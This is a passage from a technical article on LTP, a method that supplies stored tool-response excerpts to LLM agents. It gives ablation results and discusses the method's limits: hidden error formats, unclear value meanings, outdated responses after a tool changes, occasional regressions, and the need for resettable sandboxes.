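| Half the trial episodes, on four of the eight groups | 38.00% | 14% |
| One excerpt per step instead of three | 41.31% | 59% |
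| At most 600 characters per step | 39.25% | 31% |
| At most 3,600 characters per step | 43.25% | 86% |

Covering many tools matters more than choosing trial calls carefully. Calling tools at random kept most of the gain, and the 1.25-point shortfall could be due to chance. DRAFT's explorer does much more to generate realistic requests.

Storing several responses per tool also helped. The agent sees at most one at a time, but with more records, the program can choose one that resembles the current request. A rewriter has to fit all of a tool's responses into one description, and DRAFT made a mistake when it did this for two kinds of TMDB response.

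### What stored responses leave out

LTP never shows the agent an error response, to avoid giving it an example of a failed call. Suppose the stored records include both the *Knight Rider* response and TMDB's error for person 99999. The agent will see only the first, which has no `success` flag. Although every excerpt it sees is genuine, it may well conclude that no response has the flag, which is DRAFT's fifth-round mistake, and write the program that prints "0 credits found" for a wrong ID.

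Agents can learn from failures. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.5 received written lessons from their earlier tasks. Lessons from failures raised the share of necessary tools they found from 75.2% to 81.0%. Lessons from successes raised it to 78.7% but did more to reduce wasted calls. The test doesn't measure the value of showing an agent a real error format, because failed calls returned only a general message. LTP could include clearly labeled error responses, though an agent might still copy the failed call.

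Raw responses also don't show what their values mean. An agent that sees `"priority": 4` in a task record can't tell whether 4 is the most urgent level or the least. Xu and colleagues found both conventions among the API reference for Todoist, a to-do list service, and two MCP servers that connect to it. Similarly, an agent could see many `first_air_date` values without learning that they refer to the show and not to the actor's appearance. In both cases, one accurate sentence in the tool description would be more useful than more responses.

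A stored response can also become outdated when the tool's behaviour changes. Xu and colleagues tested six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with documentation that gave the range of a value but not its meaning, and then changed the meaning. Agents with no experience of the tool succeeded in 63% of tasks, and agents with experience from before the change succeeded in 23%. That experience was the agent's own earlier conversation. Outdated experience did less harm when it was given as notes, so LTP's excerpts may also do less harm. But outdated notes still lowered success by 27 points, and recording the service's version in them recovered only seven of those points.

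Mao and colleagues suggest repeating the ten trial episodes for any group of tools that changes, but they haven't measured how well this works. When they renamed every identifier in the stored records, Qwen3-8B's accuracy changed by only half a point. This suggests that agents take the structure of a response from the excerpts and get the actual values from the live task. Renaming identifiers doesn't test what happens when the structure itself changes. A developer also has to notice a change before they can repeat the episodes, and according to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), systems that store tool use rarely track versions.

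Agents did worse on some tasks with LTP. Among the 797 tasks in the main test that Mao and colleagues could score both with and without LTP, 121 changed from failure to success and 58 from success to failure. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two runs of the same agent, so the excerpts may not have caused all 58 new failures. In another example, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on runs with LTP completed a file task without excerpts. With them, it copied the file correctly, then moved into the archive folder and tried to compare the file with one that wasn't there.

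Excerpts seem most likely to lower success when the agent already knows the tools. Mao and colleagues trained four smaller models on 127 successful runs with LTP. Without excerpts, these models had success rates 4.25 to 10.75 points higher than copies trained on plain runs of the same tasks. Adding excerpts then lowered the success rates of three of the four by 3 to 5 points.

Finally, LTP needs a resettable sandbox. This is easy on BFCL, where the file system and other services are simulated programs. Outside a benchmark, probing a tool that has side effects requires a test account, as checking claims about it does, and that account's responses may differ from the live service's.
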